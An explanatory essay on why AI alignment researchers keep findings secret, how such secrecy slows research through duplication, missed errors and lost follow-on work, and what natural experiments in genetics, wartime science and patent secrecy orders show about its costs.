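# Secrecy in AI alignment research: what it costs in speed, and whether secure collaboration tools can recover it

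## What do alignment researchers keep secret, and why?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An alignment researcher might look for training methods that make a model more honest, or design tests for whether a model behaves differently when its situation suggests that no one is observing it. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more powerful. Universities, nonprofits and the companies that build the largest models all do alignment research. The companies put much more effort into capabilities research.

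For a long time, AI researchers published almost everything. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reports that technology companies spent a decade hiring academics away from universities, partly by promising that they could keep publishing. On Thanksgiving 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, announced that it would keep most of its results inside the organisation. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no prominent group had done so before. Companies began restricting publication later, largely for other reasons. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the top firms began asking employees to keep their results quiet and in some cases to stop publishing papers, Albergotti reports. In January 2026, Semafor's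 *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* listed private research among the things slowing the exchange of ideas in AI.

### How one finding can serve both kinds of research

Publishing a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback helps both alignment and capabilities. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. The resulting model is less likely to insult its user or explain how to make a poison. It is also better at doing what the user asks, so more people pay for it, and some of that money funds a more powerful successor.

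Deciding what to keep secret is hardest when nobody can tell beforehand whether an alignment finding will also advance AI capabilities. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018), which announced MIRI's policy, offers two analogies from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound in place of a single number, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes no calculation faster. If alignment findings resemble interval arithmetic, researchers should share them as widely as they can. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a picture, and an engineer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it, yet it was central to how people discovered machine learning. An alignment insight might play the same role for some future kind of AI, and nobody can say at the time what will follow from it five or ten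 years later. People disagree about how often this happens, but the possibility alone explains why a safety group would withhold its own results.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People in AI have since shortened the phrase to "infohazard" and mostly use it to mean the information itself rather than the risk. Conjecture, an alignment company, complains in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* that some people mean information that hurts whoever hears it, while others mean information that makes a collective catastrophe more likely if it gets into the wrong hands. In alignment the word nearly always has the second meaning, and specifically refers to a finding that could speed up capabilities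 research.

Bostrom's distinctions between the ways information can do harm are more useful than his definition of an information hazard. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because it gives a malicious person the details they lack. The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction is an idea hazard, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details alone and may need only the news that somebody has succeeded. An attention hazard arises when people point to something already public, which shows others where to look.

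Cutting the technical appendix from a paper may address a data hazard without addressing an idea hazard. Conjecture's rules also cover attention hazards. Its list of presumptive infohazards includes code, techniques and theories that make neural networks train faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to speed up training, or is merely interested in using one, though neither fact contains any new science.

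Secrecy is not always the best response to dangerous information. Bostrom thinks that in many cases it is best to ignore an information hazard, because information so often does more good than harm, and clumsy attempts to suppress it can draw attention to its value. Researchers can also choose not to look for dangerous results. A digest of writing on the subject, compiled by Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start new charitable projects, adds that it matters how many other people already know the information or soon will, which is an important consideration in AI. If many do, concealment achieves little, and it makes more sense to control what people do with the information.

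### What there is to withhold

The most valuable item is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training again. Code and data come next. All of these are files, so an organisation can restrict access to them.

Conjecture found individual ideas so hard to keep track of that it prefers to seal off a whole code repository or project, reasoning that staff can remember one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepts that this also seals off a lot of harmless material. Plans are worth hiding too, since a competitor could use a list of the directions a group is pursuing, or has dropped, to decide where to spend effort. A project's existence can also be worth hiding. In Conjecture's view, even colleagues with no need to know would ideally not learn how many secret projects the company has.

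Researchers also keep negative results secret, including failed experiments and unflattering findings about a product. Former researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, claimed that it had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such findings seldom teach anyone to build a stronger system, but they can be exactly what an alignment researcher elsewhere needs.

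### Four motives

Fear of harm is the motive for secrecy that is particular to this field. Bostrom calls the underlying worry a development hazard, meaning that progress in some area of knowledge leads to bad consequences no matter who makes it. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Five years later, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, given how potent he expected AI to become.

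Another reason for secrecy is commercial advantage. The same article describes a Google rule from early 2023 that let researchers publish only after the company had had a chance to use their findings in its products.

Security against theft overlaps with both, but it concerns people who take material that nobody offered them. In Bostrom's military example, a country develops a weapon, spies obtain the blueprints, and in the next war "we battle our own inventions". A group may therefore need to guard findings it never meant to publish, and the more it has produced, the more it needs to guard. Conjecture uses its infohazard rules to prevent leaks, such as an employee saying too much over dinner, and relies on separate security measures to stop spies.

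The remaining motive is wanting to work undisturbed on half-formed ideas. Soares writes that MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for effects on AI capabilities, and that they said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. He also thought it a waste of time to explain confused early work to outsiders. Michael Faraday, for example, filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, and most scientists did better to wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations. MIRI was defending its own policy, but similar claims come from elsewhere. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members seem to have voiced less dissent after the Fed adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts. *Secret innovation*, a theoretical model by political scientists at the University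 of California, San Diego, and the US Naval War College, implies that secrecy can help risky, high-reward projects survive an early phase in which managers at open institutions would reject them.

Outsiders often cannot tell which motive is behind a decision to keep research secret. OpenAI gave safety reasons for publishing less when doing so also suited it commercially. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. The motives can also conflict over a single document. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported on negotiations between AI companies and embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access to a company's systems. One person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information an assessor needs to judge a model's risk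 can be the same information a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

### Four forms

The simplest form of secrecy is never publishing. Under MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit. This reverses the norm in ordinary science, where researchers have to justify keeping results secret.

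Delaying a paper is milder than withholding it entirely, though a delay with no end date is hard to tell apart from never publishing. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarised by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

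Compartmentalisation limits each piece of information to the people who need it, even within one organisation. Conjecture sorts its projects into public ones, private ones that certain groups may know about, and secret ones with a written list of every person who knows. Conjecture reasons that if each person independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, then *n* people all keep them with probability *p* to the power *n*. For thirty people, that is 74% when *p* is 99%, 21% when it is 95% and 4% when it is 90%. The calculation is crude, since people differ and a slip to a friend is less serious than a slip to a competitor, but it shows why a secret that everyone in a company knows is unlikely to last.

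A restricted circle is a group of chosen outsiders who may see material that is not public. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set one up in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can insist on narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access, and those on Anthropic's lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish.

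| Motive | Usual form | Why they go together |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of harm | Never publishing, or delay with no fixed end | Nobody can take a finding back once it is out, and its uses may take years to appear |
| Commercial advantage | Delay for a set period, or until a product ships | A lead over rivals loses its value with time |
| Security against theft | Compartmentalisation | Every additional person who knows is another way out |
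| Undisturbed work | Delay until the idea is mature, with a few trusted colleagues in the know | The need for quiet ends when the idea is clear enough to explain |

These are tendencies, and Conjecture is an exception because it compartmentalises mainly out of fear of harm. The table has no row for sharing with chosen outsiders because this is usually a concession that an organisation with any of the four motives may make when it needs their help or endorsement. The motive does affect whom it will tell. A company guarding a commercial lead gains nothing from restricting a finding to a group that includes its competitors, even if nobody in the group leaks it. A group that fears harm, however, might be glad to tell a competitor's alignment team, provided the finding goes no further.

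### Which speed matters

Whatever the motive, secrecy keeps findings from some people who could have built on them. How much does this slow alignment research? And could secure collaboration tools, such as systems that let outsiders run experiments on material without receiving a copy, recover the lost speed without exposing the findings more widely?

Alignment work is useful only if it is ready before the systems that need it, so its speed relative to capabilities research matters more than the number of alignment problems researchers solve in a year. Suppose that alignment methods will be good enough for AI of a certain power at date *A*, and that someone will build such an AI at date *C*. The safety margin is *C* − *A*. Publishing a finding brings *A* forward by *a* months and *C* forward by *c* months, so it changes the margin by *a* − *c*. If *a* is six and *c* is two, publication adds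 four months to the margin. If *a* is two and *c* is six, publication shortens the margin by four months, so secrecy is the better choice even though it delays alignment research by two months.

Some findings, such as a test that detects when a model is lying or a report that a safety technique fails, may do almost nothing to advance capabilities. In that case, each month that secrecy delays alignment sets it back a month relative to capabilities. Soares similarly concedes that the case for hiding MIRI's own theoretical work weakens if powerful AI is very near, because new theory would have little time to influence how anyone builds it.

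*Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applauds AI companies for keeping capabilities research to themselves, because publication feeds an arms race. If so, the companies' growing secrecy since 2022 could have slowed alignment researchers but improved their position. Faster alignment research also doesn't guarantee a wider margin over capabilities research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to help with alignment and with monitoring AI systems, Free Press Journal reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But he doubts that this progress will match the possible acceleration in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. His argument appeared in OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also disclosed internal measurements of the company's pretraining progress.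 Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but considered common safety measures across the industry more urgent.

Researchers who share a finding only within a restricted circle of people who will use it for alignment are trying to keep most of *a* while shrinking *c*. It is hard to observe whether this works, because nobody knows either date in advance. Researchers can count the later papers or products that build on a disclosure, but a count of alignment papers is evidence only about *a*, and they have to rely on much weaker evidence for *c*.

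## By what routes does secrecy slow research down?

Secrecy slows research by five main routes. Groups unknowingly start the same projects. They pursue dead ends that others have already explored. Errors go uncaught because nobody outside a group sees its work, and follow-on research never starts because the people who could do it have not heard of the finding. Finally, a group whose work is hidden has trouble recruiting, raising money and finding out how good its work is. Each of these problems requires a different kind of disclosure. For instance, others can avoid duplicating a group's projects if they know its plans, but they need its data and methods to catch its mistakes.

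### Duplicated projects and repeated dead ends

Simple arithmetic shows how much effort groups can waste when they don't know what the others are working on. Suppose an alignment problem has 20 equally promising approaches, and ten groups can each test one approach a year for two years, choosing at random.

If the groups share nothing, each avoids only the approaches it has seen fail. After two years, each group has tested 2 of the 20 approaches, so the probability that it has missed any given approach is 0.9. The probability that all ten groups have missed it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On average, their 20 projects therefore test only 20 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 13, different approaches.

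Now suppose they all publish their failures after year one. In that year each group misses a given approach with probability 0.95, so together they test 20 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 8, which leaves 12. In year two each group picks one of these at random, and together they test 12 × (1 − (11/12)^10), or about 7 more, for a total of about 15.

If they share plans too, they can divide up the list, and 20 projects cover all 20 approaches.

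If exactly one approach works, the probability that somebody finds it within two years is 65% when groups share nothing, 75% when they share failures and 100% when they also share plans. Sharing failures recovers only two of the seven lost approaches, and recovering the other five depends on sharing plans, because groups choosing at the same time can otherwise pick the same approach.

The same calculation gives these averages for other numbers of groups and approaches:

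| Groups | Approaches | Tested if groups share nothing | Tested if they share failures after year one | Tested if they share plans too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20 |

As long as collisions are rare, the waste grows with the number of pairs of groups. Two groups that each test 2 of *N* approaches overlap on an average of 4/*N* approaches, and *G* groups form *G*(*G* − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling the number of approaches therefore roughly halves the waste, and doubling the number of groups roughly quadruples it. With 20 groups and 20 approaches, secretive groups miss only two or three approaches, but more than half of their 40 projects are repeats. Groups that shared plans would have tested all 20 approaches in one year.

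The model's least realistic assumption is that groups choose approaches at random. If all ten agree on which approaches look best, they all test the first in year one and the second in year two, covering only two between them. Publishing failures then makes no difference, because every group has had the same ones. There is some reason to expect such clustering. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, cite theoretical work showing that competing research teams tend to choose less varied projects than would be best for society.

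AI research agents also tend to choose the same approaches. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trying to improve a language model all picked the same public dataset as their main source of training data within the first hour. They could read one another's files by then but did not start writing shared notes until almost 15 hours later. None ran a controlled comparison with another source. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that teams of agents working on alignment problems also converged on one training method per problem. These agents probably think more alike than human research groups, whose differing skills and tastes lead them to somewhat different choices. The choices of human alignment groups may therefore fall somewhere between random and unanimous.

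Sharing findings does not by itself divide the work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared their attempts and notes while working on software for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them separately built the same two features, and neither second version improved the best score. This is one episode from a run of 290 attempts, so it doesn't show how common such duplication is. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) uses a model of a search through sixteen boxes to show how duplication can happen. Pooling everyone's clues produces a better ranking of the boxes, but if the searchers are then all given the same single answer, they all open the same box.

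The model also overstates the waste in one respect, since it assigns no value to repetition. A first attempt may have failed because of a bug, so a second failure makes it safer to abandon the approach. The model also leaves out the time that groups spend writing up failures and reading about them.

Companies have a reason to conceal dead ends even when writing them up would take no effort. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two firms and two lines of research. Each firm gains when its rival works in the wrong direction, so neither reveals its failures, and the rival repeats them. Firms also give up on the risky line too early, partly because a firm that hears nothing cannot tell whether its competitor is still trying or has already failed. This logic applies to an AI company protecting a product, but not to a nonprofit that wants everyone's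 alignment research to succeed. The nonprofit would have a reason to conceal a failure only if it feared that the failure would teach others something about capabilities.

Unpublished failures slow research partly by depriving other groups of judgement. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that a senior scientist is valuable largely because years of failed attempts have taught them which directions look promising. A newcomer to alignment who cannot read about failures has to acquire that sense by repeating them.

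### Errors that no outsider catches

When scientists disclose a finding, others can test it, which Barba Navaretti and colleagues count as one of the two main benefits of disclosure to science. Without outside tests, a closed group may build on a mistake for years. Researchers who can rely on the findings they start from can also take more risk in the rest of the project.

Alignment research may suffer more than capabilities research when secrecy keeps out outside perspectives. Developers who overrate a model's abilities usually find out when it fails at a task, but they may not discover that they have overrated its safety until much later. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom speculates, without giving measurements, that safety engineering is more vulnerable to groupthink and gains more from outside perspectives.

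Outsiders can check only what a paper discloses. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers that documented at least five of the items needed to reproduce them rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. More than half still fell short, and the figures don't cover work that companies never submitted.

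This kind of slowdown may be the easiest to prevent without publishing. A few competent reviewers within a restricted group can rerun an experiment, provided they are independent enough to report that it failed.

### Follow-on research that never starts

Secrecy can leave a finding with a group that lacks the resources or ability to exploit it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe reducing this risk as the other main benefit of disclosure. Suppose that one group in ten has the skills to take a given finding further, and that these skills are spread at random. If the discoverers tell nobody, there is a 10% chance that the finding is with a group that can use it. If three groups know it, the chance that at least one can use it is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. With ten groups, the chance is 65%.

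This loss is harder to detect than duplication, because two groups can later discover that they ran the same experiment, but a project that nobody thought of leaves no record.

Sometimes researchers can start work on a result just from knowing that someone else has achieved it. Bell Laboratories invented the point-contact transistor in December 1947 and kept it secret for about seven months. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 25 organisations could have made one if they had known it was possible. An alignment group could likewise sometimes prompt useful follow-on work by announcing that a method works while withholding the details. If the method also advances capabilities, the same announcement is an idea hazard.

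More follow-on research is not always better. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), people played a treasure-hunting game with and without protection for whoever made the first find. Protection cut follow-on searching by 13%, but some of the lost searching would have been wasted, because several players were competing for the same two remaining treasures. Protection in the game resembles a patent more than a secret, because rivals can learn from a patent which areas to avoid, but under secrecy they have to guess.

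### Recruiting, funding and judging unseen work

Researchers like to publish because it shows what they can do. Bostrom thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from a reputation, and that it gives companies a selfish reason to be open. Firms have to weigh this benefit of openness against the disadvantage of informing competitors. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses this tension. A secretive employer can try to make up for the lost reputation with higher pay, which is easier for a large AI company than for a nonprofit.

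Funders cannot observe how hard a researcher works, and research depends heavily on luck, so a poor result may come from a lazy researcher or an unlucky one. Economists call this an agency problem. Published results at least let a funder reward success. A donor to a group whose work is nondisclosed-by-default sees neither the effort nor the results, and has to rely on the founders' reputation and past papers, which favours established people over newcomers. Without publishing, the group's managers also lose an outside standard to compare their work with.

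### Why researchers share too little

Open science has its own solution to the agency problem. The standard economic account is Dasgupta and David's *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), and Barba Navaretti and colleagues, including Dasgupta, restate its main argument. They distinguish Science from Technology by whether researchers disclose their findings or keep them for profit, rather than by subject. A publicly funded military laboratory that hides its results therefore belongs to Technology.

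Any number of people can use a written finding at once without using it up, so once it exists, society does best if everyone has it. But a discoverer who gives it away cannot charge for it. It is also hard to sell, because a buyer wants to know what the idea is before paying, and by then the buyer has it. In a free market, people will therefore produce too little of this knowledge or hide what they produce.

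Science solves much of this with the rule of priority, which gives credit for a discovery to the first person to announce it. Scientists can earn that credit only by giving up exclusive possession of the finding, so personal ambition leads them to disclose it. Almost all the credit goes to the winner, because a runner-up could have copied the result and claimed to have reached it independently. With no other income, research would be very risky for anyone without private means. Universities reduce the risk by paying a fixed salary, usually tied to teaching, with promotions and prizes on top.

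Priority still leaves too much unshared because it rewards finished successes. A scientist gains little by publishing a failure, and may hold back a partial result in case a rival uses it to reach the more important one. *MACC* (2026) attributes repeated testing of the same hypotheses to this kind of withholding. Suppose writing up a failed experiment would take one group a month and save nine other groups two months each. The field would save 17 months overall, but the group that published would lose a month, so somebody would have to pay it, require it to publish or persuade it to do so as a favour.

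Dasgupta and David conclude that the norms of open science serve the long-run growth of knowledge well, but don't allocate research effort perfectly and depend on adequate public funding. Their theory only partly applies to alignment. It explains why an academic hoards half-finished work and a company hoards nearly everything, but a group that fears harm also withholds finished successes, giving up the credit that would normally have rewarded its openness.

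Economists also dispute whether more sharing always speeds up discovery. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) found that sharing partial results can delay a solution if it deters important researchers from taking up the problem.

### Openness in AI over the short, medium and long term

Bostrom applies this economics to AI as a whole, without at first separating alignment from capabilities. He expects openness to spread existing techniques to more users in the short term. He considers this effect positive but small, because so much was already public when he wrote.

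The medium term is long enough for new research, so incentives matter. A law or norm requiring every developer to be open would reduce duplication, but it would also make new ideas less profitable and might reduce research spending. A company could still gain from being first, from the skills its staff acquire by doing original work, or from owning something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom finds the overall effect of such a requirement ambiguous. When a single developer chooses to be more open, most of the incentive problem disappears, and he thinks this would plausibly speed up AI, particularly if the developer shares theory or better research processes.

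A more recent model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that a general publication rule could slow capabilities research. Under the rule, every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, so none can gain a lead by doing more research, and each takes account of the whole danger that its work creates. With three laboratories, the research share falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% when the model removes only the contest between them. The result depends on laboratories publishing everything, because they have a reason to speed up again if they can do private research on top of the shared findings.

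Over the long term, Bostrom worries less about speed than about how close the race is. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. If making an advanced system safe takes six months after the rest of it works, a developer with a year's lead has time to wait, but one with a month's lead doesn't unless it is willing to let a less careful competitor go first. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system run much more slowly.

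Bostrom also argued that greater openness in AI generally could leave alignment further behind, because safety work was likely to be fairly open anyway and so had less to gain from additional openness than capabilities research did. That premise looks weaker now that companies reportedly withhold unflattering findings about their own models. As alignment research becomes more secret, it has more to gain from disclosure. Bostrom treats openness about safety techniques as clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else, and wants outside researchers to contribute to safety work on similar terms. In terms of the safety margin, he recommends disclosures with a large *a* and a small *c*, but he gives no method for identifying them.

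### When the loss is small

Duplication wastes little work when there are few groups or many approaches. Two groups choosing at random among 20 approaches would, on average, duplicate a fifth of one approach over two years. Groups with different expertise may duplicate less. Groups can also learn roughly what others are doing without reading their papers, because staff who change jobs take ideas with them.

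A small field is protected from duplicated work, but not from the other ways secrecy slows research. If only one group works on a problem, nobody else is in a position to notice its errors.

Secrecy can also slow research only a little when the work has to proceed in sequence, because extra groups then add little. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their task, whereas one working alone wrote 40 and reached 78.2%. The parallel laboratories reached each level of accuracy sooner. The final difference may be small because they duplicated experiments, or because the remaining improvements were hard to find.

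Secrecy delays the solution to a problem when the time each step takes is unpredictable. Suppose that solving a problem takes five steps, each of which depends on the one before. If every step takes any group exactly a year, ten groups finish after five years whether they are secretive or open. Secrecy then wastes a lot of work without causing delay, but this holds only if the steps take a predictable time, as a long training run might. Suppose instead that each group has even odds of needing one year or three for each step. Open groups can all move on as soon as the fastest has finished a step, so they have a 99.5% chance of solving the problem in five years. A secretive group can do so only if it finishes all five steps in a year each, and the chance that at least one of the ten manages this is 1 − (31/32)^10, or 27%.

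## What happened in other sciences when findings were closed off or opened up?

Calculations like these rest on guesses about how researchers choose projects and how long each step takes. To measure the loss, economists have looked for events that closed off some findings and left similar ones open, or later released findings that had been closed. In these natural experiments, the event replaces random assignment, so the result is only as reliable as the match between the affected and unaffected findings. Most of the evidence comes from genetics, wartime science and patents, and most studies measure the amount of follow-on research.

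### Genes under contract

The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories had to post each new sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started sequencing in 1999 and stopped in 2001, when it released an incomplete draft. By 2003 the public project had also sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

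Celera controlled the genes that it alone had sequenced, but anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. Users could not pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for data that they knew would be free by 2003. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

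Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that entered the public domain as soon as they were sequenced, in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each linking them to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for the public genes. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the public genes.

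The contracts don't explain all of this gap. The public project had first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and left less promising ones for Celera. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers about each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000, which cut the gap in publications from 0.88 per gene to 0.33. She summarizes the effect as a 20–30% reduction in later research and product development, but the adjusted results vary quite widely around that range. Relative to the average for all genes, the reduction is about 15% for publications, 23% for diagnostic tests and 35% for having at least a tentative link to a trait.

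She also followed each gene over time. Celera's control reduced publications on a gene by 0.11 a year, or about 45% of the average. Publications rose in the first year after a gene became public and stayed up. She saw no sign of a burst followed by a fall, as there would have been if researchers had merely been saving their papers until the contract lapsed.

Her cleanest test uses only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount published about a gene beforehand does not predict its year. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged, but the share of genes with a tentative link to a trait did not, and it was still lower in the 2003 group when the data ended in 2009. The figures are consistent with that group having permanently lost a year of research.

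Williams suggests that this mild restriction mattered because bargaining over licences put people off. A firm with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera, which could then develop the test itself. Academics could use the data for free, but even they were unsure of the terms. One told Williams she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

The study's main weakness is that it cannot separate research that never happened from research that moved elsewhere. Suppose two equal sets of genes would each have attracted 100 papers, and a contract restricting one set moves ten papers to the other. The restricted set now has 90 papers, 18% fewer than the open set's 110, but the total is still 200. Science would still lose something if researchers moved to worse projects, but less than 18%.

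Williams measures the harm from restricting data that already exists, but not how much of that data would have existed as soon without the prospect of selling it. The estimates therefore don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Before the company existed, the public project planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced that it would sequence the genome within three years, the project moved its target up to 2003, and many observers saw a connection.

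### A war that split science in two

Celera's contracts affected 6% of human genes, whereas the First World War cut scientists off from half the world's leading laboratories. Before 1914, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its former allies until 1926.

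In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Before the First World War, some of these scientists had relied much more than others on research from what became the enemy side. In the United States, 32% of biochemists' pre-war citations to leading research were to work from that side, mainly from Germany, compared with 6% for biologists. After 1914, American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in top journals, relative to American biologists.

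The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, but citations to its pre-war research did not fall disproportionately. If scientists had still been reading enemy work and had stopped citing it out of patriotism, citations to the older papers would presumably have fallen in the same way.

The war itself is harder to rule out as the cause, since students went to the front and chemists went to work on poison gas. The result holds when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, allow for each country's war deaths, and compare only scientists in the same field and camp. They also matched more than 6,500 obituaries to their sample and found no sign that scientists who had relied on foreign work died at a higher rate. However, output also seems to have fallen among scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries, with a drop about half as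 large. The estimates are too imprecise to show clearly that losing the enemy's research did more damage than losing an ally's.

The loss depended heavily on the quality of the missing work. Dependence on the most-cited 1% of enemy papers reduced output at least twice as much as dependence on the top 3% or 5%. Scientists of above-median productivity lost between five and fifteen times as many papers as those below the median, partly because they had been publishing more.

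Original work suffered along with routine work. Scientists cut off from leading research introduced fewer new technical terms (successful ones from the period include "isotope" and "hormone"), and fewer of their terms appeared in later patents. Their yearly chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by about 0.1 percentage points, to nearly zero. That estimate is based on 234 nominees, so it is less certain than the one for publications.

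### Patents under secrecy orders

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret if their applications touched on national defence. The office would grant no patent while an order was in force. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The office had issued 11,182 orders by mid-June 1945, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber, and it lifted nearly all that remained on 30 November that year.

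*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses filing dates to estimate the effect of secrecy, because simply comparing secret patents with open ones would make secrecy look beneficial. Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and those patents went on to collect more than one and a half times as many citations as others of the same type and year. A secrecy order on an application from 1940 or 1941 delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, while one on an application from 1945 caused hardly any delay. If secrecy holds back follow-on work, late secret patents should do better than early ones, relative to open patents of the same year.

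Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. By a separate estimate, they received about 1.65 times as many citations in total. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open show no such pattern. Neither do firms' citations of their own patents, which makes sense because a secrecy order could not hide an invention from its owner. Gross found no detectable effect for contractors within the programme, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers.

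Most of the loss was temporary. Patents with shorter secrecy were more likely to be cited in applications filed three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions. Shorter secrecy mainly affected whether a patent was cited at all. Gross could not detect an effect on the chance of being cited many times, so other inventors may have reached the most important ideas anyway.

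The effect on the firms lasted longer. Firms with a high share of secret patent applications in a technology were more likely to stop patenting there, and the difference was still visible in 1960. Small firms and those without a government customer reacted most strongly. The firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross doubts it, because he would then expect large firms to have reacted more.

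Citations are an awkward measure for this period. The patent office printed none before February 1947, so they miss any follow-on invention patented earlier. Examiners rather than inventors chose most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions are similar, but the later inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. To check, Gross traced new technical words from patent titles and found much the same pattern. Besides hiding information, a secrecy order also delayed the inventor's exclusive rights and could keep a product off the market. Almost no new chemical terms from secret patents appear in Du Pont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946, while about a tenth of those from ordinary patents do. Some follow-on work may therefore be missing because nobody could sell it.

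Unusually, Gross also asks whether secrecy kept information from spreading, and it seems to have done so. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped.

### When access became easier

Other studies also examine what happened when access became easier, as it did with the release of Celera's genes and the mass lifting of secrecy orders. The closest to Williams in design is by Murray and colleagues, who studied mice genetically engineered for research. DuPont's rights restricted access to certain types. When those restrictions ended, citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20–40% relative to papers on unaffected mice, according to a 2008 draft that Williams cites. Scientists can cite a paper about a mouse without using the mouse, so citations are only indirect evidence of how much the mice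 were used in experiments.

Furman and Stern studied biological resource centres, which collect living material such as cell lines and send it to laboratories on request. They found that researchers are more likely to build on material once it is in a centre, according to Iaria and colleagues. This may be partly because depositing material makes it easier to trust as well as to get. A laboratory that promises to send its samples to anyone who asks may still be slow to send them, or may run out.

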